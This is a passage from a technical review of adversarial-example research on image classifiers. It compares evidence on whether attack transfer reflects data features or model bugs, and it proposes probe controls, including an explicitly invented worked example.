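Shared blind spots could explain the transfer but not the accuracy on ordinary photographs, so the correlation favours the explanation based on features. However, the correlation has only five points, and it compares whole architectures, so it does not show whether the perturbations that transfer are the ones that contain features. Testing this requires changing the perturbations while keeping the architecture fixed.

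### An attack that does not transfer

Nakkiran did this with an attack designed to fool one network and no others. Besides the attacked model f, he trained ten more ResNet-18s, f₁ to f₁₀, from new random starts. For a picture with true label y and target c, his update rule is

x(k+1) = Π [ x(k) − α · ( ∇ₓ L(f, x(k), c) + meanᵢ ∇ₓ L(fᵢ, x(k), y) ) ]

The first gradient pushes the attacked model, f, towards "airplane", and the second keeps the other ten models on "dog". Any change that would make all the models predict "airplane" lowers the first loss but raises the second, so the attack has to find changes that affect only f.

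Nakkiran then tested the pictures on another new ResNet-18 that was not used in the attack. He also built shifted-target sets with both kinds of attack and trained a new network on each. The ℓ∞ limit was 8/255, and the ℓ2 limit was 2.5, five times the ℓ2 limit in the 2019 experiment.

| | PGD, ℓ∞ | Non-transferring, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 | Non-transferring, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked model | 99.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
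| Transfer of the target label to a new model | 52.1% | 0.8% | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Retrained network, agreement with true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Retrained network, agreement with shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% | 27.3% | 70.8% |

The new attack fools the model it targets almost as reliably as PGD, but it rarely transfers to other models. A network trained on the resulting images learns to associate the visible object with the wrong label. Nakkiran concludes that standard PGD finds features, but that bugs are also abundant.

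The 2.5% accuracy on true labels does not by itself show that the perturbations contain no features. The second gradient rewards any change that increases the ten networks' confidence in "dog", so the attack may have added faint dog patterns to the dog picture. In a shifted-target set, the new network would learn the wrong rule from these patterns, just as it does from the visible dog. Nakkiran mentions an alternative that subtracts the ensemble's gradient towards the target and does not directly reward dog patterns. He found that it worked well for small limits, but the published version was easier to optimise for larger ones.

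A random-target set avoids the problem, because extra dog patterns carry almost no information about a label drawn at random. Crawford and colleagues built one with Nakkiran's attack, and a network trained on it reached 11.3% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Their shifted-target version gave 7.8%. The non-transferring perturbations therefore contain almost nothing about the target class that a new network can learn. The 11.3% is also well below the 23.5% that Goh obtained from robust feature leakage alone, which makes sense because the ten other networks also use robust features and the second gradient opposes any shift in them.

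In their reply to Nakkiran, Engstrom and colleagues took the failure of both transfer and learning as further evidence that the two are linked. When they added his data to their plot of learnability against transfer, the new point "fits neatly onto the trendline". It may be the most informative point on the plot, because Nakkiran changed the perturbations directly.

The figures for ordinary PGD support their argument less well. They argue that the patterns in the perturbations outweigh the visible object because a retrained network agreed with the true labels more often than with the shifted ones. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ experiment, the network agreed with the true labels 23.7% of the time and with the shifted ones 40.4% of the time. He used ten steps of PGD instead of 100, a different size limit and a smaller network, and any of these could explain the reversal. How strongly PGD adds features to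 an image evidently depends on how one runs it.

### A score for each picture

Crawford and colleagues turned transfer into a score for single pictures. They trained four more networks in the same way as the attacked model, from different random starts, and averaged their outputs. With f̃ for this average, x for the clean picture, x + δ for the attacked one, y for the source class and y′ for the adversarial label, the score is

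score = JS( f̃(x), f̃(x + δ) ) / ρ(y, y′)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two lists of probabilities are and is zero if they are identical. The divisor ρ is the average distance between the ensemble's outputs for two clean pictures, one from class y and one from class y′. Dividing by ρ is necessary because a more confident ensemble produces larger distances between any two classes. A score of 1 means the perturbation changed the ensemble's output as much as replacing the dog picture with a real airplane picture would. A score near 0 means the ensemble's output hardly changed, which marks the attack as an adversarial bug.

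The attacks used 100 steps of targeted PGD on CIFAR-10 test pictures. The table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.05 for three kinds of training. Sharpness-aware minimisation adjusts the weights so that the loss stays low even after a small change to them.

| ℓ∞ limit | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4% | 9.2% | – |
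| 3/255 | 32.3% | 8.0% | – |
| 5/255 | 10.4% | 1.8% | 29.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 26.1% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 18.1% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 2.3% |

Crawford and colleagues conclude that weak attacks often exploit bugs, while stronger ones mainly change features of the data. For an adversarially trained network, this shift occurs at a much larger limit on perturbation size.

Bugs made up a smaller share of successful attacks at 3/255 than at 1/255, but their number roughly doubled because more attacks succeeded. The ordinary network classified 94.1% of clean pictures correctly, 66.5% under attack at 1/255 and 3.7% at 3/255, so the attack flipped about 28% of the test pictures at the lower limit and 90% at the higher one. Multiplying these percentages by the shares in the table gives bugs for about 14% of all pictures at 1/255 and 29% at 3/255.

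PGD also continues after the label changes. With a limit of 8/255, it may flip the label early by exploiting a bug and then use its remaining steps to add airplane patterns, which lower the loss further. Bugs still exist at this limit, since Nakkiran's attack found them for 98.6% of pictures. The table gives scores only for finished pictures, so a picture like this would get a high score even though a bug first made the network err.

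The cut-off of 0.05 is also very low. If an ensemble's confidence in "dog" falls from 98% to 90%, with the rest split evenly between two other classes, the score is about 0.16, although the ensemble still answers "dog". Most attacks above the cut-off could therefore have failed to transfer in the usual sense. Crawford and colleagues found that only 0.2% of successful attacks at 8/255 scored below 0.10. In Nakkiran's test at the same limit, almost half of the PGD attacks failed to make a new network predict the target label. The two studies used different networks and numbers of steps, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

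The score can err in the other direction when the ensemble is very confident. If the probability of "dog" falls from 99.97% to 99.3%, the score is only about 0.05, but the log-odds, the scale on which a network adds up evidence, fall by more than a third. Some supposed bugs at 1/255 may therefore be small changes to real features, large enough to change a network's label for an image near its decision boundary but too small to show in the ensemble's probabilities.

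A high score can only support a claim about "data features" in general. It does not show that the changed features are non-robust, because robust feature leakage would also change the predictions of every model in the ensemble.

### Augmentation and sharpness

If a network has learned to ignore small crops, rotations and colour changes, the features it relies on should survive them, and so should a perturbation that works through those features. This prediction does not involve the ensemble, so it is a useful check on the score.

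Crawford and colleagues attacked test pictures towards random wrong labels within a limit of 16/255, once with ordinary PGD and once with Nakkiran's method for making attacks that don't transfer. They then applied the random changes used in training to the attacked pictures. The attacked model still gave the target label for 95.1% of the ordinary attacks, but for only 3.9% of the non-transferring ones. It returned to the true label for 85.7% of the non-transferring attacks.

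The difference is too large to be noise, and it supports the idea that the two kinds of attack work differently. But part of the 85.7% may come from the second gradient in Nakkiran's attack. If that gradient adds dog patterns to the dog picture, the attacked model can also use them, and it will predict "dog" as soon as a crop or rotation disrupts the bug. A cleaner comparison would use ordinary PGD attacks that happen not to transfer.

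The bugs were fragile, which suggested that they occupy narrow regions. Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss around individual pictures and found a sharp minimum around a bug, whereas the loss around a high-scoring attack was about as flat as around a natural picture. This led them to test sharpness-aware minimisation, which other researchers had suspected might make networks learn more robust features.

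In the table above, sharpness-aware minimisation cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 51.4% to 9.2%. To test whether it also made the features more robust, Crawford and colleagues built perturbations from the ensemble's gradients alone and recorded the smallest ones that fooled the attacked model. Their average ℓ2 length was 0.38 for both ordinary and sharpness-aware training, compared with 1.61 for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues conclude that sharpness-aware minimisation protects against bugs but leaves the features as fragile as before.

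At 1/255 the numbers fit this conclusion closely. Sharpness-aware minimisation raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. If the network was still about 94% accurate on clean pictures, the attack now flipped about 15% of them. Low-scoring attacks, which are the bugs, fell from about 14% of all pictures to 1%, while the remaining attacks stayed at 13–14%.

At 3/255 the attack succeeded almost as often as before, and most of the lost bugs reappeared as higher-scoring attacks. Some of this may reflect a change in transfer more than in feature content. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that perturbations built on sharpness-aware models transfer better to ordinary networks, because the gradients of such models align better with those of other training solutions. Crawford and colleagues used sharpness-aware training for both the attacked model and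 the ensemble. This could have made the models more alike, so that a perturbation moved the whole ensemble and scored higher without any additional feature content.

### Same mistakes and different mistakes

The score has a more serious limitation as a test of whether features predict the adversarial label. It shows that the ensemble's output changed, but not in which direction. Suppose an attack makes one model classify a dog picture as an airplane. The ensemble gave the clean picture probabilities of 0.98 for "dog" and 0.01 each for "cat" and "airplane", and ρ is 0.91. The table compares three possible outcomes.

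| Ensemble's output after the attack | Dog | Cat | Airplane | Score | Gain for "airplane" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "airplane" | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Answers "cat" | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Undecided | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.32 |

The first two outcomes have the same score, but only the first is evidence that the picture contains airplane features. The third could come from a perturbation that just damages the dog features.

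In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) divided transferred attacks into "same mistakes", where the second model gives the same wrong label as the attacked one, and "different mistakes", where it gives another wrong label. In one test, they attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures on a ResNet-18 and showed them to a VGG-16. Of the 4,586 pictures that fooled the ResNet-18, the VGG-16 classified 3,910 correctly. It made the same mistake on 426 and a different one on 250, so 37% of its mistakes differed from the ResNet-18's.

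Making the models more similar did not remove the problem. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, two networks with the same architecture and initial weights still made different mistakes on about 20% of pictures after a targeted single-step attack. With larger perturbations, the networks made the same mistake more often, but the rate of different mistakes stayed level or rose.

The direction of the error may matter less for averages over many pictures. Waseda and colleagues compared many pairs of models and found that the rate at which both models made the same mistake correlated above 0.99 with the overall rate at which the second model was fooled. Pairs with high overall transfer therefore also have high transfer of the adversarial label. This correlation does not help with single pictures, which the score is meant to assess.

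An adversarial picture may still contain features of the adversarial label when another model mistakes it for a different wrong class. Waseda and colleagues suggest that one picture can contain non-robust features of two wrong classes, and that models may weigh them differently. To show that this is possible, they attacked two models at once, pushing each towards its own random target. They made two training sets from the resulting pictures, one labelled with the first model's targets and one with the second's, and trained new networks on each. When the attacked models were two ResNet-18s, new ResNet-18s reached 50.1% and 59.2% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures.

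Those accuracies are far above what Goh's leakage figure would explain, so the same perturbations can teach a network about two classes. But this attack was designed to add both sets of features, and the different mistakes that follow an ordinary attack may have another cause. There was also an exception when the attack used a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16. With the labels aimed at the VGG-16, a new VGG-16 reached 71.0%, while a new ResNet-18 stayed at chance (10.2%). The ResNet-18 reached 53.7% with the same pairing on STL-10, so the 10.2% run may have failed in training. If it did not, the patterns that helped the VGG-16 were useless to the ResNet-18.

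A directional measure would be easy to add. The last column of the invented table gives the increase in the ensemble's probability for the adversarial label, which is one such measure. An experimenter could divide this increase by the one that a real picture of that class produces, much as Crawford and colleagues divide by ρ.

An attack can also give the picture more of the patterns that the models share. When Waseda and colleagues added a third network, a DenseNet-121, to the attack on the ResNet-18, the VGG-16 made the same mistake as the ResNet-18 on 842 pictures instead of 426, and a different mistake on 216 instead of 250. However, the attack fooled the ResNet-18 on only 3,012 pictures, down from 4,586. They infer that the attack had dropped patterns that only the ResNet-18 used.

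### How the source model affects transfer

Transfer also depends on the network used to create the attack, even if the data and the perturbation limit stay the same. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon attacked 1,000 ImageNet images towards random target classes within an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. They used ResNet-50s that differed only in their adversarial training and counted how often other networks gave the attacked images the target label.

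In a second experiment, they matched pictures to a target picture in the source network's representation, as in their earlier work. They then measured how similar the two pictures' representations were in the other networks, where 1 means the representations point in the same direction. The table shows three of those networks: VGG-16, a vision transformer (ViT) and CLIP. The first column is the ℓ2 size of the perturbations used to train the source network, and 0 means ordinary training.

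| Source training | Target label: VGG-16 | ViT | CLIP | Representation: VGG-16 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 33.4% | 11.2% | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 62.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

Low transfer between two particular networks is weak evidence that a perturbation contains only bugs, because a small change in the source network's training can greatly increase transfer. Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 almost never made a vision transformer predict the target label, while those from a slightly robust ResNet-50 did so a third of the time. The first result alone would have suggested that the perturbations contain few features of the data that a transformer uses.

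The representation results also make high transfer harder to interpret. Attacks on the ordinary ResNet-50 made VGG-16 predict the target label in 40% of cases, but pictures matched to a target in ResNet-50's representation matched it much less well in VGG-16's. Springer and colleagues infer that label transfer between ordinary networks may depend on a small overlap in features, perhaps a few very vulnerable ones. This inference is indirect because the label attacks and the representation attacks used different pictures. The similarities are also hard to compare across columns. CLIP has the lowest transfer but the highest similarity in the first row, presumably because its representations of any two pictures are fairly similar. Within each column, though, slight robustness raised both label transfer and similarity.

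They think the improvement occurs because a slightly robust network relies on features that overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested, whereas a very robust one ignores many non-robust features that ordinary networks use. Similarity in VGG-16 did fall back to 0.33 when the source's training perturbations reached a size of 5.

Zhang and colleagues explain the same rise and fall with two geometric quantities, smoothness and gradient similarity. A model is smooth if the gradient of its loss changes little when the picture changes. Gradient similarity is the cosine between two models' gradients for the same picture. As the perturbations used in adversarial training grow, the source model becomes smoother, which helps transfer, but its gradients become less like those of an ordinary network, which hurts transfer. Transfer is therefore highest at an intermediate perturbation size.

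The two explanations overlap, because models that rely on the same features should have similar gradients. But a smoother source model can produce a perturbation that works on more models without any change in which features the target models use. Zhang and colleagues also tested data augmentation, including Mixup and Cutmix, which blend or splice images. The augmentations that made source models generalise best gave the worst transfer to ordinary networks, which is the opposite of what one would expect if transfer simply measured how well the source had learned the features of the data.

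### Flaws that models share

The basic reasoning assumes that separately trained models have only the data in common, but in practice they often share the architecture, optimiser and augmentation as well. The four networks in Crawford and colleagues' ensemble share all of these with the attacked model. They chose this on purpose because earlier work had found that networks of one design converge to very similar decision boundaries, and they warn that this assumption may fail for architectures whose results vary a lot between training runs. But a flaw in the shared design would cause the same errors in all five networks and be mistaken for a feature of the data.

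The data can even cause models to share a flaw that is not a useful feature. Stevinson and colleagues trained small linear networks on an artificial task in which each input value is evidence for one class and the class with the most total evidence is correct. A bottleneck with fewer dimensions than classes forced the classes to interfere with each other. The team counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but left the correct answer, recalculated from the altered input, unchanged.

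Transfer between these networks ranged from 5% to 98%. It was low when the networks had arranged the classes differently in the bottleneck and high when they had arranged them alike, which depended on correlations in the input. The perturbations changed inputs that count as evidence, but the attacks succeeded because of how all the networks compressed that evidence. From 98% transfer alone, an experimenter would normally conclude that the perturbations had changed shared features of the data. Real image networks are far more complicated, so the result shows only that such a mechanism can produce transfer, not how much of the transfer on photographs it explains.

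The training method can create common weaknesses too. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared the input regions to which different classifiers are sensitive under attack. The similarity was near zero between ordinary classifiers, and between ordinary and adversarially trained ones, but consistently positive among adversarially trained classifiers, even across architectures. Plain PGD also transferred better among adversarially trained classifiers, about as well as an attack designed for transfer. The paper's explanation is that robustness training aligns the regions that remain sensitive. The results fit equally well with the explanation that classifiers that have given up most non-robust features have to rely on the same remaining ones.

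An experimenter can narrow these possibilities by varying what the models share. Models with different architectures, each trained on separate photographs with a different procedure, would have less in common apart from the data distribution. Separate photographs matter because networks trained on the same 50,000 pictures can also learn the same chance patterns in that sample. Ilyas and colleagues note that perturbations transfer between models with different architectures and independently sampled training sets, so at least some transfer persists under these stricter conditions. But requiring transfer across such varied models will also miss features that only some architectures learn. The ordinary ResNet-50's perturbations made VGG-16 predict the target label 40% of the time and the vision transformer 3.9%, so requiring both models to agree would have excluded most of the perturbations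 that worked on VGG-16.

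## Controls that separate feature content from attack artefacts

Attacks can transfer between two models because the models share a flaw, and a probe that predicts the adversarial label from an attacked picture may be relying only on an artefact of the attack. No single score rules out both explanations, so an experimenter has to run the same test on several kinds of altered pictures, each of which lacks one possible cause of a positive result.

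The tests below use two networks, models A and B, trained separately on clean pictures. The attack targets model A and does not use model B. A linear probe takes as input the 2,048 units of model B's last layer before the output.

### Training and test pictures

The easiest test to pass trains the probe on attacked pictures with their adversarial labels and tests it on other attacked pictures. Success shows only that the attack leaves a different trace for each label, which attacks usually do. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied data poisoning, in which someone alters pictures so that nobody can train a useful network on them. They fitted a linear model to the perturbations alone, labelling each one with the class of the picture it was added to. The model fitted 100% of the perturbations from a targeted attack and 91.5% of those from an untargeted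 one, but only 49.9% of clean pictures. If each source class has one fixed target, predicting the source class is equivalent to predicting the adversarial label.

A clean-to-attacked test trains the probe on clean pictures with their true labels, then evaluates it on attacked pictures, counting the adversarial label as correct. The probe cannot have learned to recognise attacks because its training data contains none. If it classifies the attacked dog as "airplane", the perturbation has moved B's representation in a direction associated with airplanes in clean pictures.

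The same test on A's representation would be circular, because a new probe trained on A's clean activations would nearly duplicate the output layer that the attack has already fooled. With B's representation, the test is close to counting how often the target label transfers, but the experimenter can also restrict the probe to chosen units.

An attacked-to-clean test trains the probe on attacked pictures with adversarial labels and tests it on clean pictures with true labels. Traces of the attack cannot help the probe pass, because the clean pictures do not contain them. The test is the retraining experiment with most of the network frozen, so it is quick to run but somewhat easier to pass. Training a network from scratch is still the stronger demonstration, because B has already learned from true labels which patterns matter, and the probe only has to learn which class each pattern goes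 with.

A perturbation with weak features could fail the clean-to-attacked test but pass the attacked-to-clean test. To pass the first, the perturbation has to outweigh the visible dog in B's representation. It can pass the second with a much weaker effect, because a probe can learn from a small shift towards "airplane" that recurs over thousands of pictures.

### The choice of target

The attacker's choice of target determines how well a probe can score without detecting the perturbation. The table shows this for a probe that recognises the visible object perfectly but detects nothing else, with ten equally common classes.

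| Target | Attacked to attacked | Clean to attacked | Attacked to clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted by one class | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Random, all ten classes | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Random, true class excluded | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |

With shifted targets, every attacked dog has the label "frog", so a probe that recognises dogs from robust features can predict the adversarial label perfectly. Training and testing the probe on these attacked pictures is therefore an invalid test, although shifted targets are the stricter choice for retraining. Training the probe on clean pictures avoids the problem because the shifted labels are not in its training data.

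In the random-target set of Ilyas and colleagues, one picture in ten keeps its true label, and a probe trained on clean pictures labels those pictures correctly just by recognising the object. Crawford and colleagues excluded the true class when they tested how attacked pictures respond to augmentation, and *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) also excluded it in its attack-and-relabel experiment. This leaves nine possible targets, so the best guess is right one time in nine, or 11.1%.

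The 11.1% baseline applies only to the attacked-to-attacked test. Suppose a clean-trained probe is 90% accurate and the perturbation has no effect on it. It mislabels 10% of the pictures, and a ninth of those wrong answers match the random target, so it scores 1.1%. A clean-to-attacked score of 8% would be about seven times what an ineffective perturbation would produce, even though it would look like a failure next to 11.1%.

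Excluding the true class also counteracts the robust feature leakage that Goh measured, though the shifted-target set gives stronger protection. Suppose a feature is 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else, and the attack moves it by δ towards the target. No picture labelled "dog" shows a dog, so the feature averages δ among them. Among pictures labelled "cat", one in nine shows a dog, whose feature the attack has lowered to 1 − δ, so the average is (1 − δ)/9. As long as δ is below 0.1, the feature still points away from the label "dog", and a simple learner will not benefit from it.

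### Perturbations without class content

Adding a fixed random pattern for each label imitates an attack whose perturbations identify the label but contain no features of its class. The experimenter generates ten random patterns, draws a label for each picture as before, and adds that label's pattern to the picture. A probe can easily predict the labels from these patterns, although they have nothing to do with airplanes or frogs. A result that also appears with these patterns is therefore not evidence of feature content.

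Yu and colleagues showed how readily networks learn such patterns. They made the patterns without using the pictures, by generating random points around the corners of a many-dimensional cube, with one corner for each class, and enlarging each coordinate into a block of 8 by 8 pixels. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with these patterns added scored 13.5% on clean test pictures, compared with 94.7% when trained without them. The training pictures kept their true labels, so the network could have learned from the visible objects, but it mostly did not. In the control described here, the pattern is the only cue to the label, so a network should learn it even more readily.

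Three details decide whether the control is fair:

- The pattern has to be as large as the attack. Yu and colleagues allowed an ℓ2 length of about 1.3 on CIFAR-10, more than twice the 0.5 of the 2019 experiment.
- The network has to detect the pattern. When Yu and colleagues left out the blocks and used independent values for each pixel, networks trained with random crops and flips still did well on clean pictures, so the pattern had not displaced the objects. Before concluding anything from a failure on clean pictures, the experimenter should check that the network or probe can read the labels on new pictures with the pattern.
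- True labels must not enter the training. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) found that networks trained on poisoned pictures often still learn general features in their inner layers. In that setting the pictures kept their true labels, and a fresh output layer fitted to clean data would bring those features out.

The pattern must also be random, not optimised. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) used PGD to find single patterns that each push many pictures towards one target class. When enlarged, these patterns contain recognisable pieces of the target, such as dog heads and car outlines. A new ResNet-18 trained on pictures with these patterns added, labelled as the target class, scored 23.2% on clean pictures from ten groups of ImageNet classes, compared with 74.5% for ordinary attacks. An optimised pattern therefore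 contains some class content, which would make the control too similar to the attack, although leakage may account for part of the 23.2%.

Park and colleagues take the lower score as a sign that shared patterns contain weaker non-robust features. The score was 57.4% when they optimised each pattern on eight pictures and 21.8% when they used 32. The network may instead have memorised the few repeated patterns, which would leave it little reason to learn anything more general from them. The transfer results support Park and colleagues' explanation, because the shared patterns also transferred less well to models that had never trained on them.

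Adding random noise of the same size as the attack tests whether any disturbance that large would produce the score. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, PGD usually pushes many values to the limit. Noise drawn uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255 has only 58% of the ℓ2 length of a perturbation with every value at the limit, so noise with each value set randomly to −8/255 or 8/255 is a closer match. With random targets, noise contains no information about the label, so it should score the same as an ineffective perturbation in all three tests. The noise control is more informative for untargeted attacks, where a general disturbance could push many pictures into the runner-up class.

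Shifting a perturbation across its image gives a closer match to the original than noise does, because the shifted perturbation has exactly the same length and texture. Park and colleagues did this with wrap-around, so that pixels leaving one edge came back at the other. Ordinary targeted perturbations stopped working after a shift of more than eight pixels, when the attacked model gave the target label for only 10% of the images, presumably the tenth that already belonged to the target class.

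Non-transferring attacks are the hardest of these controls. They fool A almost as reliably as PGD does, but a new network trained on their examples learns almost nothing about the target class. They therefore test whether a score comes only from the attack's success. The targets should be random, because with shifted targets any source-class features the method adds would distort the retraining score.

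### Comparing groups of units

To claim that information about the label is concentrated in non-robust units, the experimenter has to show that these units predict the label better than others do. Comparing them with the robust units is unfair if the groups differ in size, since a probe usually does better with more inputs. Comparing them with random sets of the same size avoids this problem and also shows how redundant the representation is. If 500 random units out of 2,048 predict the label as well as the 500 least robust ones, the information is spread over the whole layer.

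*Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) looked for directions that distinguish ordinary ResNet-18s from adversarially trained ones, and compared them with several controls. Random directions that had gone through the same ranking step scored 0.795, while directions derived from shuffled group labels scored 0.474. A method that scored 0.80 would therefore be much better than the shuffled-label control but barely better than the random directions.

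The experimenter should choose the non-robust units using different pictures and a different attack from those in the test. Choosing them by how far they moved in the test itself would make the result circular. Using different pictures alone does not solve this, because the same attack may move the same units on every picture, whatever those units respond to. If the experimenter selects units with an untargeted ℓ2 attack on picture set B and tests them with a targeted ℓ∞ attack on picture set A, units that move far under both attacks are more likely to be fragile in general.

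Choosing units with a sparse probe, one that may use only a few of them, is unreliable. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) explains that when several units are correlated, the standard sparsity penalty selects among them arbitrarily, so a second run can return a different list that predicts the label equally well.

### Control tasks with random labels

A powerful enough probe can find a way to predict almost anything from 2,048 numbers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this for probes that read parts of speech from a language model. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as

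selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe's similar accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about the representation, because it could have scored nearly as high by memorising words.

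Control tasks must be adapted before they can be used with pictures. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks assign random tags to words, and because words recur, a probe can learn the tags in training and apply them to the test data. Photographs don't recur, so if every picture gets its own random label, no probe can beat chance on new pictures, however powerful it is, and its failure is uninformative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes control tasks simply as random labels for inputs, which omits the structure that training and test data must share.

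For attacked pictures, the source class can provide that structure. A control task in their sense would give every source class one arbitrary label. A shifted-target set does exactly this, so a probe that scores 100% on it has solved the control task.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same logic to language models. Because a probe could exploit a state's position in the text, one control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The equivalent for pictures is to shuffle the adversarial labels among pictures of the same source class. This keeps the number of dogs labelled "cat" unchanged but breaks the link between each label and its perturbation. With random targets, the control probe's accuracy should fall to 11.1%. With an untargeted attack, it will be higher because some wrong labels are common for a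 given class, and this accuracy measures how well the source class alone predicts the label.

If the experimenter attacks each picture several times, all versions of a picture must go into the same data split. Otherwise a probe could match a test picture to a version in its training data and, in a control task that gives each picture one label, output the label it learned for that picture.

Later work criticised control tasks on several grounds. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a network with random weights. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on both the representation and the probe's capacity, and selectivity does not isolate either. Voita and Titov proposed measuring description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels using a probe, including the bits needed for the probe itself.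 *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites one layer at which Voita and Titov's real and control tasks had similar accuracies, 97.5% and 91.9%, but description lengths of 85 and 470 kilobits.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the distinction between reading a representation and learning the task. They argue that the most accurate probe, however complex, gives the best estimate of how much information a representation holds about a label. They also point out that a representation cannot hold more information than its input. For an attacked picture, whatever information B's units hold about the adversarial label is already in the pixels. On this view, an attacked-to-attacked test mainly measures how easily a probe can extract that information.

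The objection applies less to the clean-to-attacked test, because a probe trained on clean pictures has no opportunity to memorise attack artefacts, however powerful it is. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) makes a similar point about language-model directions that researchers derive from one dataset and apply to another. These directions are not fitted to the test data, so their capacity is not the main concern, and random labels are not the only available control. For the attacked-to-attacked test, *Excess Separability* (2026) suggests a useful second comparison besides random labels, which is the best classifier built from surface differences alone. Here that could be a classifier that uses only simple pixel statistics, such as the variance in each colour.

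### A worked example

The following protocol and its results are invented, but a reader with a few graphics cards could run it.

1. Train ten networks on clean pictures from different random starts and form five pairs, each with an attacked model A and a reader B.
2. Set aside three groups of 10,000 pictures that no network has trained on. Use the first to choose units, the second to train probes and the third to test them.
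3. On the first group, run an untargeted ℓ2 attack on B. Call the 500 useful units whose correlation with the class suffers most "non-robust", and draw 100 random sets of 500 units for comparison.
4. For each picture in the other two groups, draw a random wrong class and attack A towards it with ℓ∞ PGD. Make three more versions of each picture with the same label and a perturbation of the same size, using a non-transferring attack, a fixed random pattern and random noise.
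5. Run the three tests on each version.

Each cell gives the percentage of labels that the non-robust units predict correctly, followed by the average percentage for the random sets. Both figures are averages over the five pairs.

| Perturbation | Attacked to attacked | Clean to attacked | Attacked to clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 92 / 71 | 34 / 26 | 29 / 21 |
| Non-transferring attack | 64 / 38 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
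| Fixed random pattern | 99 / 83 | 2 / 2 | 5 / 5 |
| Random noise | 11 / 11 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

The noise row checks the procedure. Its labels are random, so the first test should give 11.1% and the other two close to zero. A score of 20% in the first column would mean information had leaked between the training and test pictures.

In the PGD row, the non-robust units predict the adversarial label 92% of the time in the first test, 21 points better than random units. Attack artefacts are enough to explain this whole gap, so it is not strong support for the claim that non-robust features predict the label. The gap is 16 points for the fixed pattern and 26 points for the non-transferring attack, although neither contains features of the target class. The experimenter selected the non-robust units because small changes affect them strongly, so they respond to small changes of any kind.

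In the second test, by contrast, the clean-trained probe recovers the target label from 34% of the PGD pictures but only 1–2% of the control pictures. Each of the three controls shares one property with PGD (the size of the perturbation, a readable trace, or the attack's success on A), so none of these properties can explain the difference. The PGD perturbations must contain something that B associates with the target class. However, random units reach 26%, so most of this effect is not specific to the units the experimenter called non-robust.

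In the third test, a probe trained on the PGD pictures classifies 29% of clean pictures correctly, far more than probes trained on the controls. The fixed pattern leads to 5% rather than zero because a probe that relies on the pattern is less likely to learn that a picture of a dog never has the label "dog". Repeating this test with shifted targets would show whether the result holds when the object is fully misleading. A flaw that A and B share could still raise the PGD scores in the second and third tests, so at least some pairs should combine different architectures.

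The non-robust units beat the random sets by 8 points in both of these tests. With 50,000 test results for each figure, sampling error over pictures is only about half a point either way, and both gaps look secure. But the pictures are not the only things that vary. *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry* (2025) notes that probe accuracies often vary sharply between training seeds. The claim concerns networks of this kind in general, and for that purpose the sample consists of five pairs:

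| Gap in points, by pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean to attacked | 3 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 11 | 8 | 3 to 13 |
| Attacked to clean | 14 | −3 | 10 | 2 | 17 | 8 | −2 to 18 |

Each interval uses the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, counting each pair as one observation. The first gap's interval excludes zero, but the second's includes it, even though both gaps have the same mean and the same number of test images.

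Reusing the ten networks in every combination would give 90 pairs of attacked model and reader, but these would not be independent, because a quirk of one network would affect all 18 pairs that include it. The control probes also need to be trained more than once. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies sequence models, trained its control probes on ten shufflings of the labels for each of three model seeds. In the invented example, more test pictures would hardly narrow the second interval. With the same spread between pairs, narrowing it to 5 points either way would take about 13 pairs.

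## Interventions and the limits of causal claims

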